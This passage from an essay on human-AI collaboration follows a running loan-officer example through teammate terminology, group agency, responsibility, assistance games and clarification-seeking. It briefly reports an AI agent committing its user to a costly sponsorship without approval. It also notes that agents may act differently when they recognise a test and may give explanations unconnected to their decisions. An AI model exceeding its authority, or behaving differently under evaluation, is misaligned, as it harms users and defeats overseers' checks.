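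The obvious reply is that language models do answer when asked why. An officer can ask an AI agent why it recommends refusal, object that the applicant has repaid the debt, and get a new recommendation. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) describes agents that change their subgoals in response to results and further instructions. Zhang and Varshney's claim that tasks done with AI "remain static", unlike human joint work, is therefore no longer a good description.

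Their better answer is that AI systems only simulate giving reasons. They report no experiment on this, but the officer could test part of it by checking whether the agent's stated reasons drive what it does. Suppose the agent says it recommended refusal because of an old debt. The officer can delete the debt from a copy of the file and run the agent again. If it still recommends refusal, the debt wasn't decisive. If deleting the debt changes the recommendation, but altering details the agent called irrelevant does not, the explanation is probably a fair guide to the decision.

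A harder test is whether a reason the agent accepts affects its later decisions. The officer may convince the agent that a quiet winter is not a sign of trouble. If the agent agrees but marks down the next seasonal business in the same way, the officer has changed only what the agent said in that conversation. Human colleagues also misreport their reasons and go back to old habits, so an occasional failure wouldn't distinguish machines from people.

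An agent that passed both tests would be useful, because the officer could find its mistaken premises and correct them. It would not satisfy Zhang and Varshney, who say that even a perfect model of human minds would fall short without consciousness. Their view excludes a machine that lacks consciousness however well it exchanges reasons, yet they leave the "tricky problem" of AI consciousness to future work. A narrower requirement seems easier to defend, namely that a partner must be able to change what it does because of a reason and keep to the change. People could find out which AI systems meet this requirement, and for what kinds of decision.

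### The word "teammate"

Other critics are more concerned with the effects of calling a machine a teammate than with what acting together is. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might find them untrustworthy and would reject them from their teams. Shneiderman quotes their conclusion in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They thought the label led people to expect a human colleague's abilities, and that people were then disappointed. *Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* repeats their complaint that researchers set out to create robot teammates without properly considering the people who would work with them.

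Groom and Nass wrote long before people could discuss a loan with a machine in ordinary language, so their prediction that people would reject machines as teammates is less convincing now. Their warning about expectations may matter more, because a system that talks like a colleague can lead people to assume it also notices what a colleague would.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that the teammate idea leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do best. He describes a rescue robot whose designers turned its camera images into text messages about what it was "seeing", although the operators would have learned more, and faster, from a photo or video. He contrasts this with what he calls "supertools", such as the Bloomberg Terminal, a system for displaying financial data. More than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for it, and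 it lets them quickly find a great deal of information.

A supertool can still do a lot by itself. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman's approach usually aims for high automation and high human control together. For the lender, this could mean a screen showing the applicant's income month by month, what lowered the score, and how similar borrowers had repaid. A more teammate-like design might send a friendly message recommending refusal. An officer looking at twelve months of income would have had a better chance of spotting the seasonal pattern. (A designer could provide both, of course.)

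Shneiderman's other main concern is responsibility. He says computers are never legally or morally responsible, and approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted", since the name makes clear that a pilot is responsible for them. He also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that human-like robots can lead people to expect the robots to take responsibility.

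Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, raises the different moral objection that talk of collaboration credits the machine with the work of the people behind it, including poorly treated workers in the Global South. This would be a good reason to avoid the word even if machines met every philosophical condition for collaborating. Sarkar also points out that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration", but this is a weaker argument because AI systems can make choices about how to do a task and hammers can't.

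CASSIS (2023), a research center at the University of Bonn, argues that collaborators must have similar status, or at least behave as if they did. That would seem to rule out a parent and a toddler rolling a ball to each other as collaborators.

It is less clear how much harm the word "teammate" does. *What's in a Name?* (2026) notes that its use for AI has spread faster than the evidence about its effects. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, propose that people who think of a robot as an advanced tool will argue with it about methods, while those who think of it as a humanlike teammate will see disagreements as personal. If so, an officer who saw the system as a teammate might avoid a quarrel by accepting a doubtful refusal from it. This is a theory, though, not an experimental result. Companies also have a commercial reason to like the word.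 The analyst firm RedMonk says "AI teammate" has dominated the marketing of such products for years, and gives Asana's AI Teammates as the leading example.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the argument over names to the 1960s, when Douglas Engelbart imagined computers as extensions of their users and J. C. R. Licklider imagined them as partners. Bruni et al., who build human-machine systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick". Shneiderman doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, but he objects when designers treat the word as a design instruction.

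### When the user cannot foresee the means

Shneiderman's supertools mostly do what their users direct them to do. AI agents choose many of the steps themselves, which makes it harder to think of them as instruments.

Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and in the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

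Köhler anticipated the general problem and, like Nyholm, doesn't accept unpredictability as an excuse. Unpredictability is harmless in a chess program, but relying on an unpredictable armed robot is reckless. Most useful systems are somewhere in between. They are reliable, but as with a well-trained attack dog, nobody can completely rule out a harmful mistake. People who knowingly take that risk often bear the responsibility.

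This explains why Heyneman could not simply blame the agent. It is less useful for deciding how to divide the blame between him and the developer. Yao makes a similar point about the law. Courts may accept that AI agents will foreseeably go wrong in some way, which helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how much of the fault belongs to each party. The comparison with dogs is also weaker here, because everyone knows roughly what a dog might do. An agent with access to someone's email can make promises, publish accusations or buy things, and a user who wants it to set up a few meetings may not think of any of these.

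Yao limits "pure tool" use to cases where a person controls the machine step by step. In joint planning, either the person sets the objective and the agent works out how to reach it, or the AI system makes a recommendation and the person carries it out. In "autonomous drift", the agent changes its subgoals or takes steps without the user's approval. An incident can move from one type to another, so the question about Davos is whether Heyneman had ever accepted sponsorship as a means.

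Yao uses the term "joint planning" but does not regard AI systems as real partners. They create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and people taken in by it check the systems less. Yao says that current systems do not form we-intentions but cites a 2004 article as support, so this is an assumption rather than a finding about the agents of 2026.

Yao and Köhler disagree less than their terms suggest. Köhler's instruments include animals, which choose many of their own means, as a horse does when it picks its footing on the way to where its rider wants to go. The instrument model can therefore allow for unforeseen means if someone sets limits on them. Heyneman could have kept the agent from agreeing to any payment without asking him, and its developer could have made that the default.

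The lending system presents a different difficulty, because at the busiest hours the officer carried out its recommendations, and it is odd to say that the officer was using it. The lender was using it, and had also arranged the officer's day so that there was little time to disagree. The officer still deserves some blame, but the instrument served the purposes of the lender, which is an organization made up of managers, officers, developers, rules and software rather than a person.

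## The view that the mixed group is itself an agent

An applicant whom the lender has wrongly refused will probably complain to the lender, not to the officer or the software. People often talk about organizations as agents, saying that a company wants to expand or that a government has broken its word. Some philosophers take such talk literally. When they consider a mixed group, they ask whether the group as a whole has aims and judgments of its own and a way of acting on them. They no longer have to ask whether the AI system has the mind of a partner.

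### Conditions for a group agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential theory of group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. It starts from conditions that apply to any agent, whether a person, a robot or a company. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three:

- **Representation:** it has states that encode how things are.
- **Motivation:** it has states that encode how it would like things to be.
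- **Action:** it can respond to its surroundings and pursue its goals in line with its representations.

This is a low standard. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet it, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. A lender meets it more impressively, since its accounts and credit models represent borrowers, its business plan sets a profit target, and it makes loans accordingly.

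Anthony Quinton objected that to talk about a group's beliefs is just to talk indirectly about its members' beliefs. List accepts that this may be true of loose groups such as the working class, but argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. He takes this as a provisional reason to believe they are agents, just as physicists' need for certain forces in their explanations is a reason to believe in those forces. The argument is weakest in claiming that there is no other way to explain what these groups do, since a historian might explain the same events through the decisions of managers and the rules they followed. The dispute continues. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Tomasello's research and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

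People can act together without forming a group agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five Elements of Group Agency*, imagines people on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act jointly, but we can't tell from how they are organized what they would have done with a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and these procedures can outlast the people who follow them.

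### When a group disagrees with all its members

A group's judgment can differ from that of every member. List shows this with a three-judge court, an example that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager (1986). The example works just as well with an imaginary loan committee of an officer, a manager and an AI system. The lender requires the committee to approve a loan if, and only if, the applicant has enough income and manageable debts and will put the money to a sound use.

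| | Enough income? | Manageable debts? | Sound use? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member finds one fault, so all three would vote to refuse the loan if the committee voted on it directly. If the committee instead votes on each requirement and then applies the rules, each requirement passes by two votes to one and the committee approves the loan.

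Refusing is awkward too, because the committee can't tell the applicant which requirement she failed. For each requirement, a majority thinks she met it.

The committee can't adopt the majority view in every column without contradicting its own rules. According to Pettit, roughly any procedure that settles each question only from the members' views on it can run into this problem. One remedy is to vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If they conflict, the members discuss which to give up. Here, they must either approve the loan or decide that the applicant fails a requirement after all. If nobody changes their mind, the group ends up with a view that most of its members reject. Pettit concludes that a group agent has to make up its own mind, because it can't simply derive its views from its members' votes.

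The AI system only has to answer yes or no, which suits a theory that sets aside whether it has a mind. But the arithmetic would be the same if coin tosses supplied its answers, so the table doesn't show that the AI system is a member of the committee in the same sense as the officer and the manager.

### Members and machinery

Pettit requires the members of a group agent to go along with it intentionally, which means at least knowing that their actions contribute to what the group does. They may do so unwillingly, like a worker who takes a bad job to avoid starving. A hive can also behave as a single agent, but Pettit thinks its bees act more or less mechanically. The lending system is more like a bee than the reluctant worker, because it produces scores without any representation of the lender. On Pettit's account, which is about groups of human beings, the system is part of the machinery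 the lender uses to decide, but it isn't a member.

A lender can be an agent whether its officers are all human or some have been replaced with software. List (2021) suggests in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that group agents are a kind of AI system with social instead of electronic hardware. Companies and robots both combine information from different sources, update their beliefs and act on them. If an agent can be made of brains, circuits or departments, a lender that replaces some officers with software has changed part of its hardware but may still be the same kind of agent.

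List also points out that a group agent, unlike an AI system, consists of people and can't act unless some of them do. People usually design an AI system and start it running, but it may then need little or no human input. Even when the Zhejiang firm left its lending decisions entirely to an AI system, people still ran the firm.

### Three criteria for a hybrid agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that people and AI systems can together form a new kind of collective agent, even if the AI systems aren't conscious. It proposes three criteria:

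- **Goal alignment:** the parts work towards a unified set of goals, and the AI system's objectives fit human values.
- **Functional complementarity:** the people and the AI system contribute different abilities and together do what neither could do alone.
- **Stable interactivity:** they keep adjusting to each other reliably, even when conditions are uncertain.

Unlike the cells in a body, the people in such a system remain agents and can change its goals. The article also distinguishes two levels of integration, only the second of which produces a collective agent. In "weak equivalence", the person and the AI system work in parallel, and their combined output is comparable to that of an unmixed system. In "strong equivalence", continuous feedback in both directions joins their work into a single process.

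One objection is that counting everything that contributes to thinking as part of the thinker leads to "cognitive bloat". A scholar writing a paper relies heavily on Google and Wikipedia, but it would be absurd to count Google's servers as part of her mind. The article answers that a component counts only if it is inseparable from the way the system processes information, and indispensable to it. This test may still be too broad, since a lender's customer database could pass it. The article's better point is that an AI system, unlike a notebook, can change in response to its user while also changing how the user thinks.

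The other objection is that real collaboration requires mutual understanding, which comes from lived experience. On this view, an AI system can't feel the weight of a defendant's remorse as a judge can. The article replies that judges also have to infer remorse, often in biased ways, and that people who act together don't share a single consciousness either. It argues that collaboration depends on the parties responding to each other reliably. For example, a radiologist learns to interpret a tumor-detection system's confidence levels and errors, and feedback improves the system.

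This is a good reply to anyone who thinks coordination requires shared experience. But the article also says that diagnostic systems lack strong equivalence, partly because they can't understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas as a doctor can. By that standard, the radiologist and the tumor-detection system would not be a collective agent. According to the article, measuring strong equivalence is still a problem, so it is hard to know which real systems would qualify.

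### The officer with the system, or the lender?

The loan officer and the lending system complement each other well. Their goals are less well aligned because they weigh defaults and wrongful refusals differently. Their interaction broke down during the busiest hours, and the officer's doubts never fed back into the scores.

During those hours, the system in effect decided for both of them. Pettit notes that a group that follows a single dictator could be described as just the dictator with extra powers. The officer and the system at peak hours looked much like such a group, except that the "dictator" was software the lender had chosen.

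List's argument from explanation doesn't support treating the pair as an agent either. A low score and a tired officer are enough to explain the refusals. Like the people on the beach, the pair has no procedures of its own for new circumstances. If the system failed, the lender would decide what the pair did next.

The lender is a much better candidate for group agency. We naturally explain the Zhejiang firm's decision to bring back its loan officers, for instance, by what the firm wanted and what it believed about the market. An officer and an AI agent could also become a group agent, rather like a small branch, if the lender gave them a budget, a lending policy and a procedure for revising that policy.

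A fault can still lie in how the pair works together, even if the pair isn't an agent. The *Philosophies* article describes a hiring committee whose AI system, trained on biased data, gives lower ratings to people from certain groups. The human members stop questioning the ratings, and the committee discriminates more than people would have alone. The article recommends redesigning the whole arrangement instead of repairing one part. That advice is only half right for the lender. Correcting the scores for seasonal businesses would have directly prevented many of the refusals, but giving officers more time might also have let them catch mistakes nobody had discovered yet.

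### Holding the group responsible

If the lender is an agent, it can make commitments that its lending system apparently can't. Pettit notes that people who fail to act on a stated intention can claim that they misread their own minds or changed their minds. A group can't use the first excuse, because its official voice creates its intentions rather than reporting them. It can give up the second by making a pledge. If the lender promises to review every refused seasonal business by June, the applicants can hold it to that promise, even if software does much of the review.

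The group may also be able to answer for a harm when no member is responsible for much of it. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry's operator was extremely careless about safety, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that the company itself could have borne responsibility. Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to one of two older problems: many people each contributing to a harm, or a collective that is itself responsible.

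However, people may want someone to blame even when no agent is responsible. List gives the example of a freak stampede in a town center in which nobody did anything wrong and the crowd isn't organized enough to be responsible. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls what it does.

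The lender controlled its lending policy. It didn't know which good customers it had refused, but it could have found out by testing a sample. It is harder to tell whether the lender met the condition about moral judgment, because the manager counted approvals and defaults, and nobody had the job of asking whether the refusals were fair. If this means the lender couldn't make moral judgments, it escapes responsibility because of its own neglect.

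List answers that regulators should license powerful organizations only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. That might protect future applicants, but it doesn't help those whom the lender has already refused. A better answer for them is that List's condition requires only a *capacity* for moral judgment. The lender had that capacity, even though it didn't use it, because its managers could have discussed fairness at any meeting.

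In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a group understands moral matters through its human members. A mixed group is therefore culpable for a particular act only if people play an appropriate role in bringing it about. Otherwise, the group can't apply its moral understanding to that act. If the lending system had decided alone, the lender might not be culpable for any single refusal. It could still be culpable for letting the system do so, because its managers made that choice.

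Storrs-Fox doubts that the human members alone can be held responsible as a group, because they may not form a group agent by themselves, any more than a company's left-handed employees do. The humans may be coordinated only as parts of the larger organization, which includes the AI systems.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that an agreement to take responsibility for software plausibly fills a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. A lender, for example, can't settle who is responsible for its software just by signing such an agreement.

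Treating the group as an agent could let its members avoid blame for their own part in what it does. List warns against letting people escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it", and "the bank did it" could be used the same way. He therefore holds that individuals can also be responsible for what they knowingly do as part of the group, whether they carry out its decisions, authorize them or design its procedures. In the lending example, these individuals are mainly the officer, the managers and the developers.

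Blaming only those who voted for a harmful decision wouldn't be enough. If the imaginary committee approved the loan and the debt ruined the borrower, this rule would excuse everyone, because no member was in favor of the loan. But the officer and the manager knowingly took part in a procedure that could produce this result, and someone at the lender chose that procedure.

*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) argues that a decision involving AI loses moral legitimacy if it leaves no recognizable person who can explain it, apologize or repair the harm. Parks's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver wasn't paying enough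 attention. Parks claims that no Uber executive could apologize in person, which seems too strong, since leaders often apologize for their organizations. Britain's prime minister and the head of the health service in England did so after an inquiry into contaminated blood products. But an apology from the head of a lender wouldn't tell a shop owner why a quiet winter had counted against her loan application. She would need to reach someone who could open her file, explain the decision and change it.

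## Can people and AI systems know each other's goals and values?

Under all four views, the loan officer and the AI system each have to work out what the other is trying to do. In 1986, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two "gulfs" between people and computers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, sums them up as getting the user's goal into the system and understanding the system's response.

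People bridge similar gaps in understanding between themselves by using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and reason from their point of view. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this lets people anticipate others' reactions before acting. An officer who knows that a colleague fears defaults can predict which files the colleague will question. The original lending system had no model of the officer, but an AI agent could have one. Researchers have worked out in some detail how such an agent might learn what a person wants.

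### Learning goals from choices

One method is inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm calculates which rewards would make a person's observed actions the best ones, on the assumption that the person is acting efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful robots. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee"; it should want the person to have coffee. Second, people who act efficiently are often poor teachers. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

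In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the person act. Both do better if the robot learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming teaching and learning as separate goals.

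In the paper's example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expected the person to act efficiently would infer only that the person prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

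Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulation of robot navigation, with 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards and an algorithm in place of the human teacher. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. It did best when it expected the teacher to be fairly rational but to make some mistakes. A robot can't learn anything from behavior it assumes is random, and if it assumes the teacher is perfect, it can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same perfect route.

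Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, added theory of mind to the game. The person considers what the robot will learn from an action, and the robot interprets the action as a lesson. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which this lets the robot learn the person's goal in a single step, because the person can choose between actions that serve the task equally well. An officer with two equally good applications could approve the seasonal business first, as a hint to the agent. The hint works only if the agent knows that the officer is giving one, and most officers are probably working through the queue without trying to teach the agent anything.

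### When to ask

The agent could also simply ask. Suppose that it has a borderline application and doesn't know whether the officer thinks a wrongful refusal is worse (H1) or a default is worse (H2). It begins at even odds. It then sees the officer approve a similar application, which an officer would do with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.3 under H2. Its belief in H1, meaning the probability it assigns to H1, rises to

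(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727, or about 0.73.

The payoffs below are made up and measure how good each choice is by the officer's own values. Asking lowers the payoff by 2 because it takes the officer's time, but it lets the agent make the better choice.

| | If H1 is true | If H2 is true | Expected value at 0.727 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −20 | 1.8 |
| Refuse | −10 | +5 | −5.9 |
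| Ask, then choose | 10 − 2 = +8 | 5 − 2 = +3 | 6.6 |

If the agent had to act at once, it should approve, but asking is much better. With p for the belief in H1, approving is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 3 + 5p. Asking is therefore better than approving until

30p − 20 = 3 + 5p, that is, p = 0.92.

Each further approval of the same kind multiplies the odds of H1 by 8/3. After two approvals, the belief in H1 is 0.88 and asking still scores higher than approving, 7.4 to 6.3. After three, the belief is 0.95 and approving scores higher, 8.5 to 7.7.

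How much an officer loses by answering a question changes during the day. If a queue of applicants raises the loss from 2 to 10, the limit drops from 0.92 to 0.6, and the agent should approve after a single observation. The agent would then guess most often when the officer was busy and least likely to notice a bad guess.

Uncertainty about a person's values is not enough reason to ask about them. In the earlier arithmetic, one set of values required a 90% chance of repayment and the other 75%. If an applicant has a 97% chance of repaying, both sets lead to approval, so the agent gains nothing on that file by asking the officer which one they hold.

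### Why choices can mislead

The calculation is reliable only if the 0.8 and the 0.3 are accurate. Chen and colleagues noted that officers feel pressure to keep up with colleagues in approved loans. This pressure might lead an officer who fears defaults to approve the similar application with probability 0.6. Each approval would then be much weaker evidence for H1, and the agent would need nine approvals to become more than 92% sure of it. An agent whose model left out this pressure would be overconfident, becoming 95% sure after three approvals.

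*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* raises the more basic objection that people's actions may reflect their weaknesses instead of their goals, and that people may not know their goals or even have settled ones. For example, an agent that watched the tired officer during the busiest hours would conclude that the officer was content to refuse seasonal businesses. Asking the officer might not fix this, because the table works only if the officer already has an answer. An officer who has never considered how bad a wrongful refusal is may make up an answer on the spot and give a different one the next day.

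Even a settled goal can be hard to infer from what someone does. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he wants tuna. But people also care about many things they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

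He argues that we can make such predictions because people want most things for the sake of other things. Miriam wants a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. An algorithm that recorded only that she finds vaccination rewarding couldn't predict what else she would do to avoid the flu. Similarly, an agent might learn that the officer likes to see twelve months of bank statements. If it also learned that the officer uses them to understand uneven income, it could suggest tax records to an applicant who had no statements.

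This account explains well how the agent can extend what it knows to new cases, but it helps less with the question in the table. The scorpion case is easy because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. But two officers who both want sound loans and fair treatment can still disagree about how many defaults are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful refusal, and the agent can't work out that trade-off from the goals they share.

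De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI system should do when someone wants a thing because of a false belief, such as a smoker who thinks that smoking is harmless. An officer might want to refuse loans to seasonal businesses because they mistakenly believe that such businesses often default. An agent that silently followed this wish would repeat the mistake, and one that silently overrode it would be deciding for the officer. In a group whose members can talk, the agent can show the officer the repayment figures before it acts.

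### Language models as partners

Language models make part of this easier because people can tell them what they want, but the models still have to decide when a request is too vague to act on. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ask-or-act rule for language models. The model generates several guesses about what the user wants and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking.

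The researchers tested the method on simulated kitchen tasks, such as making an omelet for a user with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. When the model also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did about six percentage points better than one that always asked. The kitchen test used Llama 3.1, an old model by 2026, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

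In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the researchers allowed models without this method to reason for longer, which generally led them to ask fewer questions. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers without checking whether they had understood the question. A lender that pays for a stronger reasoning setting may therefore get a more polished report for the wrong request.

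The method also asks fewer questions when users can easily correct it afterwards, which is sensible if they do. An officer who lets recommendations through without reading them makes no corrections, and an agent could easily mistake the lack of corrections for approval. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user in their experiments, and they call tests with real users an important next step.

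Other work finds that models are poor judges of when to ask for clarification. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports earlier findings that models are far less likely than people to challenge a faulty question, and that they often ask for clarification in different patterns than people do. Developers can train models to judge this better. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant is penalized for each question during training, so a question is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve accuracy by more than the penalty.

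*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with human participants in which a robot controlled by a language model had to infer from its partner's behavior which of four arrangements the partner was aiming for. The robot began by giving each arrangement a probability of 0.25. On average, the probability of the right one rose with each update, and the full system needed fewer steps than a version without goal inference. But the tasks were so short that each allowed only two updates, and a real officer's aims are not limited to four known options.

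Two studies of AI systems interacting only with each other suggest that memory and depth of reasoning also matter. In *Readable Minds* (2026), agents playing long poker sessions built detailed models of their opponents only if their memory lasted from one hand to the next. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examines partners who reason to different depths. For example, one agent might consider what its partner wants, while the partner considers what the first agent believes the partner wants. More depth doesn't always help, so the researchers try to match the partners' depths. An agent that looked for hidden signals in every approval might likewise understand a straightforward officer less well than a simpler agent would.

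### What the officer knows about the system

Psychologists who study teams call the knowledge that members hold in common a shared mental model. It covers the task, including its goals, procedures and limits, and the team, including each member's role and strengths. Lindley and colleagues stress that members can know different things, as long as they know who knows what and understand their differences well enough to coordinate. The officer can work with the lending system without knowing how it calculates a score, but should know how heavily it counts a default and that it has no access to the interviews.

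Mistakes about the team can be as serious as mistakes about the task. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes diagnostic blind spots that arise when a clinical team misjudges whether a person or a machine is responsible for a judgment. The earlier misunderstanding over who would allow for seasonal income would be the same kind of mistake.

Lou and colleagues divide a team's awareness into three levels: noticing the same things, understanding them in compatible ways, and expecting compatible things to happen next. Human teams usually keep these aligned by comparing what happens with what they expected and correcting their understanding. This depends on a partner's aims staying stable long enough for the corrections to accumulate, and an AI agent's aims may change too quickly for that.

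Fluent language makes a mismatch harder to notice. A colleague who restates a request in good sentences has usually understood it, but a language model can produce the same sentences without having checked anything. An officer who reads "I have taken the seasonal pattern into account" may wrongly assume that the agent knows which pattern the officer means, or that it changed the recommendation because of that pattern.

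An agent's stated reasons may reveal its aims, but the officer needs independent evidence. The officer could test a particular reason, as described earlier, by changing that detail in a copy of the file. A lender can similarly test the agent's values by inferring them from its decisions. The lender gives the agent hundreds of invented applications that differ only in the stated chance of repayment, and finds the chance at which it switches from refusing to approving. If the agent switches at 90%, it is treating a default as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, whatever it says about fairness. A human colleague would notice such a test and might adjust the answers. An AI agent might also behave differently if it recognized the test, and the result holds only for the version the lender tested.

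For the original lending system, there is an easier way, because its developers chose what to train it for and could have told the officer.

### An experiment in both directions

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, measured how well people and machines learned each other's values at the same time. Each of 135 participants commanded three simulated robot scouts crossing an unknown map. The experimenters told each participant how much each of four aims mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The scouts had to infer these priorities. In every round, the scouts proposed moves and the participant accepted or rejected them. The scouts' inference took into account which feedback a helpful commander would have chosen, as in Fisac and colleagues' version of the assistance game.

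One group of 45 saw only the proposals. A second group also got a short reason for each, and a third got a fuller explanation of what the scouts would gain and give up. The researchers compared the scouts' inferred ranking of aims with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scouts scored about 0.2 with the first group, 0.4 with the second and 0.5 with the third. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.5 means they put three out of four pairs of aims in the right order. The scouts' estimates had settled by a quarter of the way through the game.

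Participants took longer to understand the scouts. Their estimates of the scouts' values settled halfway through the game when they received full explanations, and three-quarters of the way through when they received short ones. The estimates of participants who saw only the scouts' proposals did not measurably improve over the game.

The scouts' explanations also helped the scouts, probably because people who understood a proposal gave more useful feedback on it. This suggests that explaining a low score to the officer could improve the lender's system as well as the officer's decision, if the system learns from what the officer does next.

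The experiment predates today's language models, and it simplified the problem in two ways. The participants pursued values they had just been given as percentages, without the vagueness of a real officer's values. The scouts' explanations were also honest by design, because the program filled in sentence templates from the same estimates it used to plan. A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to be connected to its decision in this way.

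Better understanding did not increase trust, which was about the same in all three groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) fits this explanation, because in its simulations mismatched values reduced trust only when the risk was high. An officer's trust may therefore be a poor guide to whether the system shares the officer's priorities, especially when refusing an applicant carries no obvious risk for the officer.

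### Shared understanding at work

Goals are harder to identify in a workplace than in a game with four aims. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues observed in 2026 had its agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before it did any work. The members often gathered around the screen to answer together, and once three of them gave three different answers to the same question. They had been working on the same project and did not know they disagreed until the agent asked.

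The agent gained less from these sessions than the members did because it never received much of what they said to each other. The files recorded the members' decisions but often left out the reasons, so a colleague who took over the work later, or another agent, had to guess them.

Lindley and colleagues also studied seven members of a machine-learning research team between February and June 2026. The members met regularly and wrote down their objectives, but between meetings they came to understand them slightly differently while still believing they agreed. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. Agents in the researchers' own group could consult 186 meeting transcripts and files of stated goals, but they looked at the goal files first, even when the group had since changed its thinking in meetings.

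These cases come from a few technically skilled teams, two of which had set out to work with agents, so an ordinary lender may have more trouble. They do show that a mixed group can lose track of its goals even when the machine misreads no one, because an agent can follow the written goal perfectly while its human colleagues pursue three others.

### When the people disagree

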